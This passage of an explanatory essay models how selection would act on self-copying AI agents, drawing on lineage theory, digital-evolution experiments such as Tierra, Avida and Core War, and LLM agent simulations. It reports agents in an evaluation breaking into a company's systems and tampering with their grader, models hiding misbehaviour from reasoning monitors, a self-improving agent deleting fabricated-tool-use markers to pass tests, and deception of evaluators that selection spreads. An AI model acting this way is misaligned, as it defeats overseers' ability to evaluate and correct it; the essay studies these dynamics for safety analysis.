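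There is little evidence about what current agents want, and it doesn't point to replication in particular. Lo and Zhao describe a 2026 capability evaluation at OpenAI in which about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part in breaking into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Much of the agents' activity went into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. Someone who saw only the break-in might have taken it for an attempt to spread.

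Training can also make goals harder to see. Lo and Zhao cite an experiment from 2025 in which researchers penalized reasoning models for misbehaviour that showed in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models hid the misbehaviour instead of giving it up. If the same happened with a wish to multiply, developers who punished every sign of it would be training agents to hide it, and agents that want copies would no longer be at a disadvantage from being recognized.

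## Models of selection among AI systems that design their successors

Most of the theory so far assumes that offspring inherit their parents' traits apart from rare, random errors, but an AI system that writes its successor's code makes large changes on purpose. A mathematical model from April 2026 replaces random mutation with design. In November 2026, Lo and Zhao published two papers about agents that share risks, search for improvements and depend on people for repairs. In all of these models, selection maximizes something under certain conditions. How widely the results apply depends on whether a type's growth changes with the other types present.

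### A tree of designs

Each program in the April model has a fixed fitness, the average number of successors it leaves. People set this number by deciding how much computing power the program gets, while the program designs its successors. The possible programs form a tree with one founding program at its root. Branches never rejoin or lead back to an earlier program, and even an exact copy counts as a new program one level down.

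Suppose the founder has a fitness of 2 and designs two kinds of successor in equal numbers, one with a fitness of 3 and the other with a fitness of 1. The founder leaves one program of each kind, and those leave three programs and one program respectively. The population doubles in both generations because its average fitness is 2 each time.

The lineage exponent is the factor by which a program's descendants multiply per generation in the long run:

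g = lim Z(t)^(1/t),

where Z(t) is the number of descendants after t generations and the limit is for very large t. Its logarithm is a long-run growth rate, like invasion fitness, but it describes a whole line of descent, including successors that differ from the original program.

A program with high fitness can therefore lose to one with fitter descendants. If one program and all its descendants have a fitness of 3, its lineage exponent is 3. If a second program has a fitness of 1 but all its descendants have a fitness of 4, its exponent is 4. In the fifth generation, the second program has 256 descendants and the first has 243, and the second lineage's share of the population then approaches 100 percent.

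A program's exponent is the long-run average growth rate of its lineage. A descendant's exponent can be lower than its ancestor's but never higher, because a program's descendants include all the descendants of its successors. Some lineages have no exponent because their average growth never settles. This happens, for example, if fitness alternates between 1 and 2 and each period lasts far longer than all the earlier ones combined, so that the average keeps swinging between about 1 and about 2.

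### How fitness can fall, and how locked copies prevent it

The model allows trees in which fitness falls towards zero. For example, suppose every program designs two kinds of successor in equal numbers, one with 50 percent of its fitness and the other with 40 percent. If the founder has a fitness of 1, average fitness falls to 0.45 in the next generation, then to 0.205, and keeps falling. Selection raises the average slightly, since the 0.205 would be 0.2025 if all programs left equally many successors, but every successor is still less fit than its parent. Fisher's theorem doesn't rule this out because it assumes that offspring copy their parents exactly.

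Suppose instead that at least a fraction η of each program's successors are as fit as the program itself. Long-run growth is then at least η times the highest fitness any program in the tree can reach. Average fitness may still never settle. In one of the model's examples, a main line of programs with fitness 1 sends half its offspring into side branches, which are alternately sterile and moderately fit. If the fit branches have fitness 0.5 and half their offspring are sterile, the average eventually alternates between 0.625 and 0.4.

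A stronger condition, η-locking, requires at least a fraction η of every program's offspring to be locked copies, which are as fit as the original and produce only more locked copies. If fitness has an upper limit, η-locking ensures that average fitness converges to the highest reachable value and that almost all programs end up close to it.

Suppose the highest reachable fitness is 2 and at least a fraction η = 0.1 of unlocked programs' offspring become locked copies. The unlocked part of the population can then multiply by at most 1.8 per generation. Locked copies with a fitness of 1.9 multiply faster than that, and locked copies with a fitness closer to 2 multiply faster still, so programs close to the maximum take over.

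Locking also lets a population recover when its programs keep designing worse successors. If every unlocked program locks a tenth of its offspring and makes the rest half as fit as their parent, average fitness falls from 1 to 0.41 in two generations but recovers to 0.96 by the fifth. By then, more than nine tenths of the population are locked copies of the founder.

Locking preserves good designs but doesn't help programs find better ones, so the highest reachable fitness is the highest among designs that the programs would propose. The theorem fails if fitness has no upper limit, because a new design may be so much fitter than its predecessors that their locked copies become a negligible share of the population. If most of that design's offspring are failures, much of the population can be sterile. Finally, quantities in the model can be arbitrarily small, so a locked copy never disappears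 by accident, whereas the only copy of an excellent program in a real population might.

### Deception that adds to fitness

People may judge programs partly by appearances, so the model gives each program two traits, capability and a strategy for deceiving evaluators. Each trait adds separately to fitness, and programs design the two traits of their successors independently. With η-locking and an upper limit on fitness, selection drives both contributions to their highest reachable values. If capability can contribute up to 3 and deception up to 1, average fitness converges to 4, a level that honest programs cannot reach.

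Replacing human judgment with automated tests would remove the reward for deceiving people, though programs might still exploit the tests. The result assumes that deception never reduces a program's capability and that evaluators never become more careful.

Even if fitness reflected usefulness exactly, the theorem would not guarantee safety. It implies that programs with fitness far below the highest become a vanishing share of the population, but even one bad program might cause a catastrophe.

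### Survival of the flattest

When copying introduces many changes, a population of less fit designs can win if they tolerate changes and the fitter designs fail when anything about them changes. Biologists call this survival of the flattest, because the winners are on a low, broad peak of the fitness landscape and the losers are on a high, narrow one.

In a model from *Mathematical description of continuous time and space replicator-mutator equations* (2024), a population around a peak grows at

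K − σ/γ,

where K is the height of the peak, σ the typical size of a mutation and γ a measure of how broad the peak is. Suppose the narrow peak has K = 1 and γ = 1, while the broad peak has K = 0.8 and γ = 4. If σ is 0.1, the population on the narrow peak grows faster, at 0.9 against 0.775. If σ is 0.4, the population on the broad peak grows faster, at 0.7 against 0.6. Once σ exceeds 1, the population on the narrow peak dies out, even though its best members are the fittest of all.

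Researchers first demonstrated the effect with Avida, a platform on which small self-copying programs evolve, and later extended the work to viruses that infect bacteria, according to *Fluctuating environments select for short-term phenotypic variation leading to long-term exploration*. It has also appeared in self-copying neural networks. In *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics*, the share of lethal mutations fell as the networks evolved.

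Other results suggest that the effect requires a high mutation rate. In *Validating viral quasispecies with digital organisms*, slower replicators beat faster ones only at very high mutation rates, which real RNA viruses may never reach. In *Evolution of Functional Diversification within Quasispecies*, simulated populations on steep peaks beat those on flat ones in all but one contest. In that contest, the steep-peak population was close to the mutation rate at which it would have collapsed even without a competitor.

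AI systems that redesign themselves could make changes much larger than a virus's mutations. Suppose one program has a fitness of 3, but half of its redesigned successors are sterile. Another has a fitness of 2, and only 5 percent of its successors are sterile. Their lineages multiply by 1.5 and 1.9 each generation, so the less fit program's lineage outgrows the other. But if the fitter program made a tenth of its offspring copy themselves exactly, those copies would multiply by 3 and take over. Agents that can copy themselves exactly can thus avoid the disadvantage of a narrow fitness peak, where many changes cause sterility.

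### If fitness depended on the other programs

In the tree model, a program's fitness does not depend on which other programs are running. The results would still hold if crowding reduced every program's fitness by the same factor, because each program's share of the population would not change. But the convergence theorem does not cover frequency-dependent fitness, because a locked copy keeps the same design while its fitness could change with the mix of programs.

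The theorem could fail for the restrained agents and grabbers that share a server. Both types copy themselves exactly, so locking is complete, but average growth falls as grabbers take over. Three locked types in a rock-paper-scissors cycle would have no fixed fitness values, and so no fixed maximum to converge to.

If a program's fitness also depended on which rivals it met, the population would still multiply by its average fitness, and a lineage with higher long-run growth than all the others would still take over. But the tree of designs would no longer be enough to calculate lineage exponents. The result on deception would hold only if deception raised fitness however common it was. Suppose evaluators became more suspicious as deceivers spread, so that deception added 0.2 − 0.5p to fitness, where p is the deceivers' share of the population. Deception would then spread only until deceivers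 made up 40 percent of the population.

Exact copying could still matter when success depends on rivals. *Evolutionary game theory using agent-based methods* (2014) describes a generous strategy for a repeated game in which players can help each other. In theory, selection cannot favour another strategy over this one if the other strategy remembers only the previous round. In simulations, the generous strategy was stable only if the mutation rate was below 1/N², where N is the population size, or one in a million for a population of 1,000. Exact copying would meet this condition because it produces no mutations.

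### Matching the odds

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, study lineages whose members all face the same risk. Each agent chooses action a with an inherited probability f and otherwise chooses action b. In each generation, one event decides for everyone which action succeeds. Agents that chose the successful action leave m copies, and the others leave none. If a succeeds with probability p, a large lineage has an expected logarithmic growth of

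log m + p log f + (1 − p) log(1 − f)

per generation. This is highest when f equals p, so selection favours the lineage that matches its actions to the odds.

The table shows what happens if a succeeds 70 percent of the time and a successful agent leaves two copies.

| Probability of choosing a | Average copies per agent | Long-run growth factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.7 | 1.16 | 1.09 |
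| 0.9 | 1.32 | 0.93 |
| 1 | 1.40 | 0 |

A lineage that always chooses *a* leaves the most copies on average but disappears the first time *b* succeeds. If *a* succeeds in seven generations out of ten, a lineage that chooses *a* 70 percent of the time grows 2.3-fold over the ten generations, while one that chooses *a* 90 percent of the time shrinks by half. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) applies the same reasoning to an agent that always puts its task before rules of conduct. Its lineage dies out in the first generation in which the environment rewards following the rules instead.

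Matching is exact only because the wrong action leaves no copies. In the earlier example of shared failures, the best lineage helped more often than the system failed, because helpers also left copies in ordinary months.

In this model, a lineage's growth does not depend on the other lineages, so its growth rate is a fixed score that selection maximizes. Selection would still favor matching under some kinds of dependence, such as when successful agents have to share a limited number of new machines. Each successful agent would leave fewer copies when more agents had made the same choice, but crowding would reduce every lineage's copies by the same factor in that generation.

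Matching the original odds would no longer be best if the agents' choices changed the odds. Suppose a's chance of success is 1 minus half the share of agents that choose it. A rare type that chooses a 80 percent of the time would then gain on residents that choose it 50 percent of the time, by about 0.12 per generation. With the roles swapped, the rare type would gain about 0.08. Each type can invade the other, so no fixed score ranks them. No other type could invade one that chose a two thirds of the time, because a would then succeed two thirds of the time.

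### Faster search for a possibly wrong target

Lo and Zhao also ask how quickly a population adapts when the odds change. In their example, p rises from 0.4 to 0.6, and one agent in 10,000 already has the new best behaviour. With selection alone, the population needs about 145 generations to recover 99 percent of the growth it lost. If the other agents also learn and pass on a tenth of the remaining improvement in each generation, it needs 22 generations. If they also generate one random variant of themselves per generation before learning, it needs about six.

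Search depends on an evaluator to pick the best variant, so if the evaluator has the wrong target, more search brings the agents to that target sooner. Suppose the evaluator rewards a probability of 0.55 when 0.6 is best. The agents soon reach 0.55, and the growth rate of the lineage at 0.6 then exceeds theirs by only 0.005 per generation. Starting from one agent in 10,000, that lineage would need about 1,800 generations to become half the population. Similarly, a descendant in the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment got a perfect score by removing the markers that researchers used to detect fabricated tool use.

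Selection eventually corrects the error in this model because lineages spread according to how much they actually copy. In the tree model, people's evaluations set fitness, so selection would reinforce their mistakes. But the behaviour that copies best in this model may not be the behaviour people want, so the correction could also undo a target that people chose deliberately.

### When helping people pays

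In their other paper, Lo and Zhao work out how much help selection favours when people can restore agents after shared failures. Let q be the chance of a failure in each generation, c the fraction of its ordinary copying that a helper gives up, and s the accuracy of people's judgments. People restore a helpful agent with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s. Let h be the agents' capacity to restore themselves, relative to what people provide. If people offer no other rewards, the best share of helpful actions is

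q/c − (1 − q)(1 − s + h)/(2s − 1),

or zero if this is negative and one if it exceeds one.

If failures occur in 2 percent of generations, helping reduces copying by 10 percent, and agents cannot restore themselves, the best share is 20 percent when people judge perfectly, about 15 percent when they are 95 percent accurate, and zero when they are 85.5 percent accurate. Even with perfect judgment, the best share falls to zero if agents can provide about a fifth of the restoration that people do.

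People can also reward helpful agents in ordinary times. Selection favours agents that always help if the extra reward they can expect makes up for the copying they lose by helping. With 95 percent accuracy and a 10 percent loss, the reward has to be about 11 percent of an agent's ordinary copying. Help that only makes people richer does not favour helpers, because every lineage gains from it, including those that never help.

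Punishment is less reliable. In a version without failures or rewards, people cut the copying of agents they judge to be self-directed, and they are wrong 10 percent of the time. Agents can pretend to help, which reduces their copies by 15 percent, or copy themselves outside people's control, which reduces them by 20 percent. Genuine helpers do best only if the penalty is between about 12 and 56 percent of an agent's copies. Below that range, openly self-directed agents do better, and above it, mistaken penalties harm genuine helpers so much that pretenders overtake them. Whether deception spreads therefore depends on the penalty and on how much pretending reduces copying, whereas in the tree model deception always has an advantage.

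### How a growing AI population dilutes human support

People may be unable to restore every agent, so Lo and Zhao consider a case where people have a fixed total capacity for restoring agents. Each agent that people restore gets that total divided by the number of all agents. As the number of agents grows, each receives less from people, and its own capacity to recover matters relatively more.

Suppose people can provide 10,000 copies after a failure, and each agent can produce a tenth of a copy without people's help. With perfect judgment and the same failure rate and cost as before, selection favours agents that make 15 percent of their actions helpful if there are 5,000 agents, 10 percent if there are 10,000, and none if there are more than about 20,400. If each agent leaves more than about 1.05 copies in an ordinary generation, the population can keep growing without people's support,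 so helping disappears for good. Otherwise, failures can shrink the population enough for selection to favour helping again. Agents that cannot recover by themselves would keep helping however many there were.

An agent's growth in this model depends on the total number of agents but not on their types. A helper gets the same support whether other helpers are common or rare, so people leave most of their capacity to support them unused when few agents help. If people divided all of that capacity among the helpers, each helper would receive more when helpers were rare. With this frequency dependence, selection would favour about 10 percent helpful actions even among 100,000 agents, contrary to the prediction that helping disappears.

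When Lo and Zhao apply selection to people, a type's success depends on which types are common. Some people judge agents carefully, which lowers their own payoff, and others restore agents at random. If everyone benefits equally from helpful agents, the careful type disappears. If careful people keep some of the benefit for themselves, their type can spread, but only if it is already common enough. With the failure rate and cost used above, agents that cannot restore themselves gain nothing by helping unless more than 71 percent of people judge carefully, even if those people never make mistakes. Institutions could pay for careful judgment instead, but the model does not include institutions.

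Chance can also decide the outcome. In another version, people's capacity to restore agents grows with the human population. In 52 percent of 1,000 simulations that differed only in when failures occurred, helping took at most ten human generations to reach the level needed for human survival.

Most of these results assume that AI agents always behave in the way that is best for their growth under current conditions. When Lo and Zhao simulated the adjustment after human control ended, the median time to come close to that behaviour ranged from 600 to 2,200 AI generations, or 12 to 45 human generations. The number of agents could change greatly in that time, and the best behaviour could change with it.

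## Whether copying AI agents would meet the conditions for maximization

Lo and Zhao decide in advance how each agent's success in their models depends on the others. Other researchers have run populations of real programs and recorded how that dependence arose. Their experiments give some idea of how easily a single ranking of types breaks down.

### Programs that ran their neighbours' code

*An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes Tierra, the digital world in which parasites evolved. Its memory held 60,000 instructions. The biologist Thomas Ray started each run with one program of 80 instructions that only copied itself. The system gave every program a slice of processor time in turn. Once programs filled about 80 percent of the memory, a routine called the reaper deleted some of them, starting with the oldest and those that made errors. About one bit changed at random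 for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. Ray set no criterion of success because he thought one would leave organisms "not free to invent their own fitness functions". He ran Tierra on a simulated computer, partly because programs that evolved in the code of real machines might be hard to eradicate.

The first parasite needed only a one-bit change. The ancestor marked its parts with short patterns and found its own end by searching for the pattern there. The change made the pattern at the start of the copying routine match the one at the end of the program, so the program measured itself as 45 instructions long and copied only those. Its offspring lacked the copying routine. But programs in Tierra could run their neighbours' code, though not overwrite it, so the offspring used the copying routine of any intact program nearby and had 45 instructions to copy instead of 80.

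This parasite makes no copies when alone, so it would rank last if programs were scored in an empty memory, but it spreads among normal programs. According to Ray's *Ecology* (1995), its advantage depends on how common its hosts are. When hosts become scarce, most parasites have no copying routine within reach, their failed calls count as errors, and the reaper deletes those parasites. The hosts then recover, and the two populations rise and fall in cycles.

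Some programs of 79 instructions then resisted the parasite, and a new parasite overcame their resistance. Other programs, called hyper-parasites, captured parasites. When a parasite ran a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine kept control of the parasite's processor and used it to copy the hyper-parasite. Hyper-parasites drove the parasites extinct. Their populations consisted of close relatives, and programs evolved there that could copy themselves only in groups, until cheaters invaded the groups. Ray (1996), in *Ecological Evolution*, attributed such adaptations to other programs being a predominant feature of each program's environment.

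To see how parasites affected diversity, Ray turned off mutation and started a population with twenty sizes of self-copying program. After 30 million instructions, only the eight smallest sizes remained. When he repeated the trial with one type of parasite added, sixteen sizes remained, including the parasite. The parasite had apparently held back the programs that would otherwise have crowded out the rest. He also cut the ancestor into two programs that could not copy themselves alone but together formed a stable pair.

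Of these experiments, Tierra is the closest to a population of agents outside a controlled setting, because the programs copied themselves and nobody chose which ones succeeded. A single ancestor gave rise to types whose success depended on which other types were common, typically within the first few million instructions. But the parasites among them relied on Ray's decision to let programs run one another's code. Tierra is evidence that such dependence can arise without anyone planning it, but it may not arise as quickly among agents on real computers, which would face passwords and separate accounts.

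### Many species without a best one

Avida gives each program private memory, so no program can use a neighbour's copying routine. Programs compete for space and processor time. *The phenotypic plasticity of an evolving digital organism* explains that the program that copies faster under the current conditions comes to dominate. Researchers can also supply resources that programs gain by carrying out logical tasks.

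In *Adaptive Radiation from Resource Competition in Digital Organisms*, Chow, Wilke and colleagues supplied a mixture of resources to fixed-size populations in a world that was the same everywhere. Distinct species evolved and persisted because selection favoured programs that exploited resources few others were using. The number of species was highest at intermediate levels of supply. The theory suggests that it fell at high supply because a resource that never runs short does not limit anyone, so a specialist gains nothing by using it.

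Olson (2013), in *Evolved digital ecosystems*, asked whether a community of digital organisms settles on a best set of species. According to the BEACON Center, an evolution research centre, the researchers let communities evolve for about 60,000 generations, recorded the species, and then let them evolve for as long again. The communities still used the same resources and had the same number of species, but the species themselves had changed drastically. Shrinking a population to as little as one organism did not change the long-run average number of species. So the resources determined how many ways of life there were, but evolution did not arrive at one best species for each.

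This turnover doesn't prove that the species beat one another in a cycle. Each new species could have been slightly better than the one it replaced, or equally good but lucky. Researchers also choose which resources exist in Avida, so these results apply to AI agents only where several separate shortages limit the agents.

### Users who copy successful peers

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked three language models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, to write strategies for three games, and told them to be either selfish or collective in attitude. The models described each strategy in words and then turned it into code, producing 9,216 fixed programs.

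In the public goods game, each player keeps one unit or contributes it, and the game doubles the contributions and divides the total equally. In the collective risk game, everyone receives a benefit if at least half the players contribute. In the common pool game, players harvest a stock that regrows, but they destroy it if they all harvest intensively in a single round.

The researchers simulated 512 users, each with a model and an attitude. After playing, every user looked at one random peer and was more likely to copy that peer's model and attitude if the peer had earned more. A user copied a peer with equal earnings half the time, and one with the largest possible lead only 73 percent of the time. The researchers ran the simulation 100 times for each game and group size, for 2,000 generations each time. In the table, welfare is the players' total earnings on a scale from the lowest possible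 total (0 percent) to the highest (100 percent).

| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Common pool | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

The payoffs in the public goods game explain much of the contrast. If everyone contributes, each player earns 2, and if nobody does, each earns 1. A player who contributes gives up 1 and gets back 2 divided by the size of the group, which is 0.5 in a group of 4 but only 0.03 in a group of 64. Small groups also differ more from one another by chance, so some consist entirely of collective users, who earn enough for others to copy them.

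In large groups, the attitude that lowered everyone's earnings spread, just as grabbers displace restrained agents on a shared server. Which model was most successful also depended on the game. Selfish users of GPT-5.4 Mini made up 80 percent of the population in the collective risk game with large groups, but in the common pool game selfish users of Claude Haiku 4.5 were the most common, at 38 percent.

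In this experiment, people did the copying by imitating one another, and no agent copied itself. The selfishness came from the users' instructions. Willis and colleagues also point out that their users have no brand loyalty or switching costs, and they offer the results as a sign of risks, not as precise predictions. The experiment bears most directly on markets where customers can see how well other people's assistants are doing.

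### Programs that fight for a computer's memory

Language models can also replace random mutation. Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, had GPT-4.1 mini write and revise programs for Core War, a 1984 game in which programs in a shared memory try to make one another crash. A program's fitness depends on its opponents. When two programs fight, two points are spread evenly over the match and split at each moment among the programs still running, so a program that destroys its rival halfway through scores 1.5 and the rival scores 0.5.

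The researchers first evolved a separate program against each of 294 programs that people had written. Together, the new programs beat or tied 96 percent of the human ones, but the average new program beat or tied only 28 percent. A high score against one opponent was therefore a poor guide to success against others.

In one experiment, programs evolved in rounds. In one version, each new program had to beat the previous round's champion, and in another it had to beat up to ten earlier champions. The second version produced 77 percent fewer rock-paper-scissors cycles. Over many rounds, programs in all versions also got better against human-written programs they had never faced. Separate runs gradually produced programs that behaved more alike, although their code stayed as varied as before. This convergence was weak and showed up only in a statistical comparison of many runs.

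The cycles are the more important result for agents in the open. Once a type disappears, later types face no pressure to stay able to beat it. An open population would therefore resemble the version of the experiment with a short memory, unless old types survived somewhere. But in the experiment, researchers picked each champion. Winning a fight did not cause a program to multiply, and Kumar and colleagues did not let older programs adapt to newer ones.

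### Expansion into unused machines

No AI agents are known to evolve without human direction, so any account of how selection would affect them in the wild is an inference from theory, and the theory's implications depend on the environment.

Suppose ten fast-copying agents (F) and ten slow-copying agents (S) reach a network with room for a million agents. While compute is plentiful, F grows at 1.5 per day and S at 0.9. After ten days there would be about 720,000 F agents and 12,000 S agents, a ratio of 60 to 1. But by then F would have used up three quarters of the compute and stopped growing, while S would still be growing at 0.15 per day. S would overtake F after about 35 days.

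During the expansion, selection maximizes r, the growth rate on empty machines. This phase most resembles maximizing replication, and it lasts as long as there is room. It matters for how much damage an outbreak could do in its first days, but the type with the highest r isn't necessarily the one that would remain.

Suppose owners make room by removing 99 percent of the agents at regular intervals, regardless of type. F gains on S while the population regrows and loses ground once the machines fill up. F wins in the long run if the sweeps are less than about 15 days apart, and S wins if they are further apart. Selection then favours the type that needs the least free compute on average to recover between sweeps, which is the faster copier when sweeps are frequent and the longer-lasting type when they are rare.

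### A single shared limit

According to the theory, the type that can endure the greatest scarcity wins when a single shortage determines every type's growth and a worse shortage hurts them all. The shortage need not be of compute. Suppose agents pay rent for their machines out of their earnings, and their owners add copies whenever an agent makes a profit. A type G agent does 10 jobs a day and pays $5 in daily rent, so it breaks even at 50 cents per job. A type J agent does 50 jobs a day and pays $15, so it breaks even at 30 cents.

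If there were only G agents, they would multiply until competition drove the price of a job down to 50 cents. J agents still make a profit at that price, so they would multiply until it reached 30 cents, where G agents can no longer pay their rent. Selection here maximizes cheapness per job, which a forecaster could work out for each type before the two competed.

This score is a poor proxy for replication. If customers buy 10,000 jobs a day at G's price of 50 cents and 14,000 at J's price of 30 cents, the market supports 1,000 G agents but only 280 J agents. When J replaces G, the number of jobs rises by 40 percent and the number of agents falls by 72 percent.

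Real agents might also need scarce security credentials or a particular kind of chip, which would bring in a second limit.

### Several independent limits

Suppose agents can run on graphics processors or ordinary processors. Let x be the fraction of graphics processors that are free, and y the fraction of ordinary processors that are free. One type of agent copies itself at a rate of 2x + 0.2y per day, because it uses graphics processors well and ordinary ones badly. The other copies itself at a rate of 0.2x + 2y per day. Both types lose agents at a rate of 0.5 per day.

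If the graphics specialist is alone and leaves 90 percent of the ordinary processors free, it reduces the free share of graphics processors to 16 percent. The other specialist would then grow at 1.3 per day when rare. The same holds with the roles swapped, so each can invade the other. Together they settle where both growth rates are zero:

2x + 0.2y = 0.5 and 0.2x + 2y = 0.5,

which gives x = y = 0.227.

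These equations also limit how many types can coexist. Each type adds an equation, because its growth rate must be zero, and each limiting resource adds one unknown. With two resources, three types could all persist only if three equations held with two unknowns, which happens only by coincidence. Beside the two specialists, a generalist that copies itself at x + y would shrink at a rate of 0.045 per day. One that copies itself at 1.2(x + y) would grow at 0.045 per day, and at most two of the three types could then remain.

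Kisdi and Geritz state the bound more generally. It counts every independent quantity through which types affect one another's growth, including the numbers of predators, parasites and partners, and it also applies to populations that never reach equilibrium. The bound is a maximum, so two limits do not guarantee that two types will coexist. It is also of little help when the number of limits is unknown, and a new parasite, security filter or group of customers may add one.

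No single score determines a winner among the specialists, because none of them wins overall. Each is good at persisting when its own resource is scarce, which is more like thrift than replication. Selection within a specialty may therefore look like competition for a single limiting resource.

Evolution is still partly predictable when there are as many types as limits. None of the types can split in two, and Kisdi and Geritz prove that how each type evolves depends only on the types' own growth formulas. How the resources are replenished affects whether the types can coexist, but not which new variants can invade them. In the example, buying more graphics processors would increase the number of agents that specialize in them, but as long as both specialists survived, the free shares would stay at 22.7 percent and the same newcomers could spread.

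### Countermeasures that target common types

Security filters that learn to recognize whichever type is common can keep two types together, as in the earlier example. They can also preserve more than two. Suppose three types would grow at 1.0, 0.9 and 0.7 per day without the filters, and that the filters reduce each type's growth rate by 0.6 times its share of the population. Crowding slows all three equally. Their shares settle at about 56, 39 and 6 percent, where each type would grow at 0.67 per day without crowding.

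A new type that defenders had not yet learned to recognize could enter this population if its undisturbed growth rate were above 0.67, a third below the most common type's, because being unfamiliar would make up for copying slowly. If the countermeasures were only a third as strong, the first two types would settle at 75 and 25 percent and the third would disappear, so stronger targeting preserves more variety.

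In this example, selection increases the average undisturbed growth rate minus half the average loss to countermeasures. This quantity describes the whole mixture rather than any one type, and it differs from the population's growth rate. The population would grow at 0.69 instead of 0.67 if the types had shares of about 44, 36 and 19 percent, but selection would move it away from that mixture. The traits that spread best are those that keep a type uncommon or unfamiliar, which is only loosely connected with how fast it copies.

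Digital hosts and parasites provide some evidence that selection can favour rare types. In Avida, according to *Time-travelling pathogens and their risk to ecological communities*, a pathogen can infect a host only if the two share at least one logical task, so hosts that take up a task few pathogens perform are harder to infect. Zaman, Devangam and Ofria, in *Rapid Host-Parasite Coevolution Drives the Production and Maintenance of Diversity*, found that coevolution between digital hosts and parasites creates diversity as well as preserving it. If defenders against copying AI agents took time to adapt, the mix of agent types might keep oscillating, as the hosts and parasites did in Tierra. Countermeasures that hit every type equally would remove the advantage of being rare, but they would favour fast copiers.

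### People who choose which agents to copy

In a breeder scenario, where people control reproduction, the outcome depends on how they choose which agents to copy. Suppose a company runs every agent through the same test, never changes the test, and copies whichever agent does best. The test score is then an optimization principle, meaning that selection maximizes it, because the ranking of any two agents doesn't depend on which other agents are available. An agent's ability to copy itself doesn't affect the outcome unless the test measures it.

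A fixed score can still fail to predict success elsewhere, as it did for the specialized Core War programs, so people may prefer to compare agents directly. Suppose customers compare two agents at a time and pick the one that is better on at least two of three criteria.

| Agent | Errors | Price per job | Time per job |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 20 cents | 9 minutes |
| B | 10% | 30 cents | 3 minutes |
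| C | 15% | 10 cents | 6 minutes |

Agent A beats agent B on errors and price, B beats agent C on errors and time, and C beats A on price and time. Head-to-head contests would therefore form a rock-paper-scissors cycle, even though no customer changes their mind.

Adding up the costs breaks the cycle. If a minute of waiting costs the customer 2 cents and an error costs $1, a job costs 43 cents with A, 46 with B and 37 with C, so C wins. If a minute costs 4 cents and an error costs $2, the totals are 66, 62 and 64 cents, so B wins. Each set of prices ranks all three agents, but customers who value their time differently would prefer different agents, and several agents might survive by serving different customers.

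Judging by the Core War results, a company would probably see fewer cycles if it tested each new agent against many former champions rather than only the current leader. Copying successful users may not raise average earnings, because an assistant's earnings may depend on what the other assistants do. In simulations by Willis and colleagues, everyone used the same rule for copying better-paid peers, and average earnings still collapsed in large groups.

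The chosen agents become numerous, but nothing else in this situation resembles maximizing replication. An agent that tried to multiply would gain only if doing so improved its score or if it could bypass the people who choose.

### Why selection may still look like hill climbing

Someone who expects selection to produce efficient replicators could accept all these examples and reply that selection can be powerful without an exact score. In each of the five situations, selection removes types that cannot replace themselves. If each member of a type leaves 0.9 copies on average, a population of 1,000 is expected to fall below one in 66 generations. Over short periods, or among similar types, a type's success may hardly depend on which types are common, so evolution looks like a climb towards better replicators.

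The theory supports part of this. Metz and Geritz note that when types are nearly alike, their shares change as if each had a small, fixed advantage. Suppose agents with copying speeds of 2 and 1.9 share a pool of compute. The slower type grows at 0.042 per day when it is rare, and the faster type declines at 0.044 per day once the slower type has nearly taken over, so the slower type's advantage barely changes during the takeover. For F and S, which differ much more, the corresponding figures are 0.15 and 0.3. If frequency dependence is weak in Metz and Geritz's sense, the population also ends up near a peak of an approximate score.

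There is experimental support too. Results from the long experiment with *E. coli* fitted a consistent ranking, and evolution in Tierra could look like hill climbing. When every program received about the same processor time, as *Evolving Parallel Computation* describes, selection strongly favoured short programs, and self-sufficient copiers shrank from 80 instructions to as few as 22. But the advantage of being short depended on how processor time was allocated. Ray could also allocate it in proportion to length, which removed that advantage, or more than in proportion, which favoured long programs.

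So the reply justifies some forecasts. A developer who measures the growth of several similar agents in their actual surroundings can reasonably project their shares a few weeks ahead if the surroundings stay much the same. The developer can also reasonably expect agents in the open to lose obvious inefficiencies, such as wasting compute that they need for copying. To check how far to trust the approximation, the developer could measure one agent's advantage over another when it makes up 1 percent of the population and again when it makes up 99 percent. A fixed score will work for that pair if the two figures are close, but not if their signs differ.

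The projections become unreliable when the agents' surroundings change, and the agents themselves may cause that change. In the network with room for a million agents, for instance, someone projecting from the first ten days of data would wrongly conclude that F would keep winning.

Removing types that cannot replace themselves is also a weaker filter than it sounds. Tierra's parasite could not copy itself without hosts, yet it persisted among them, so whether a type can replace itself depends on which other types are present. People can also sustain a type that fails to replace itself. If each member leaves 0.9 copies and a company releases 100 new ones every generation, the population settles at 1,000. A type also passes the filter if each member leaves just one replacement, as in any population that stays the same size without new releases. Selection for more copies then resumes only if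 a variant appears that can grow among the residents, and that variant may have an advantage because it uses fewer resources, is unfamiliar or is preferred by a customer, rather than because it has a greater tendency to copy itself.
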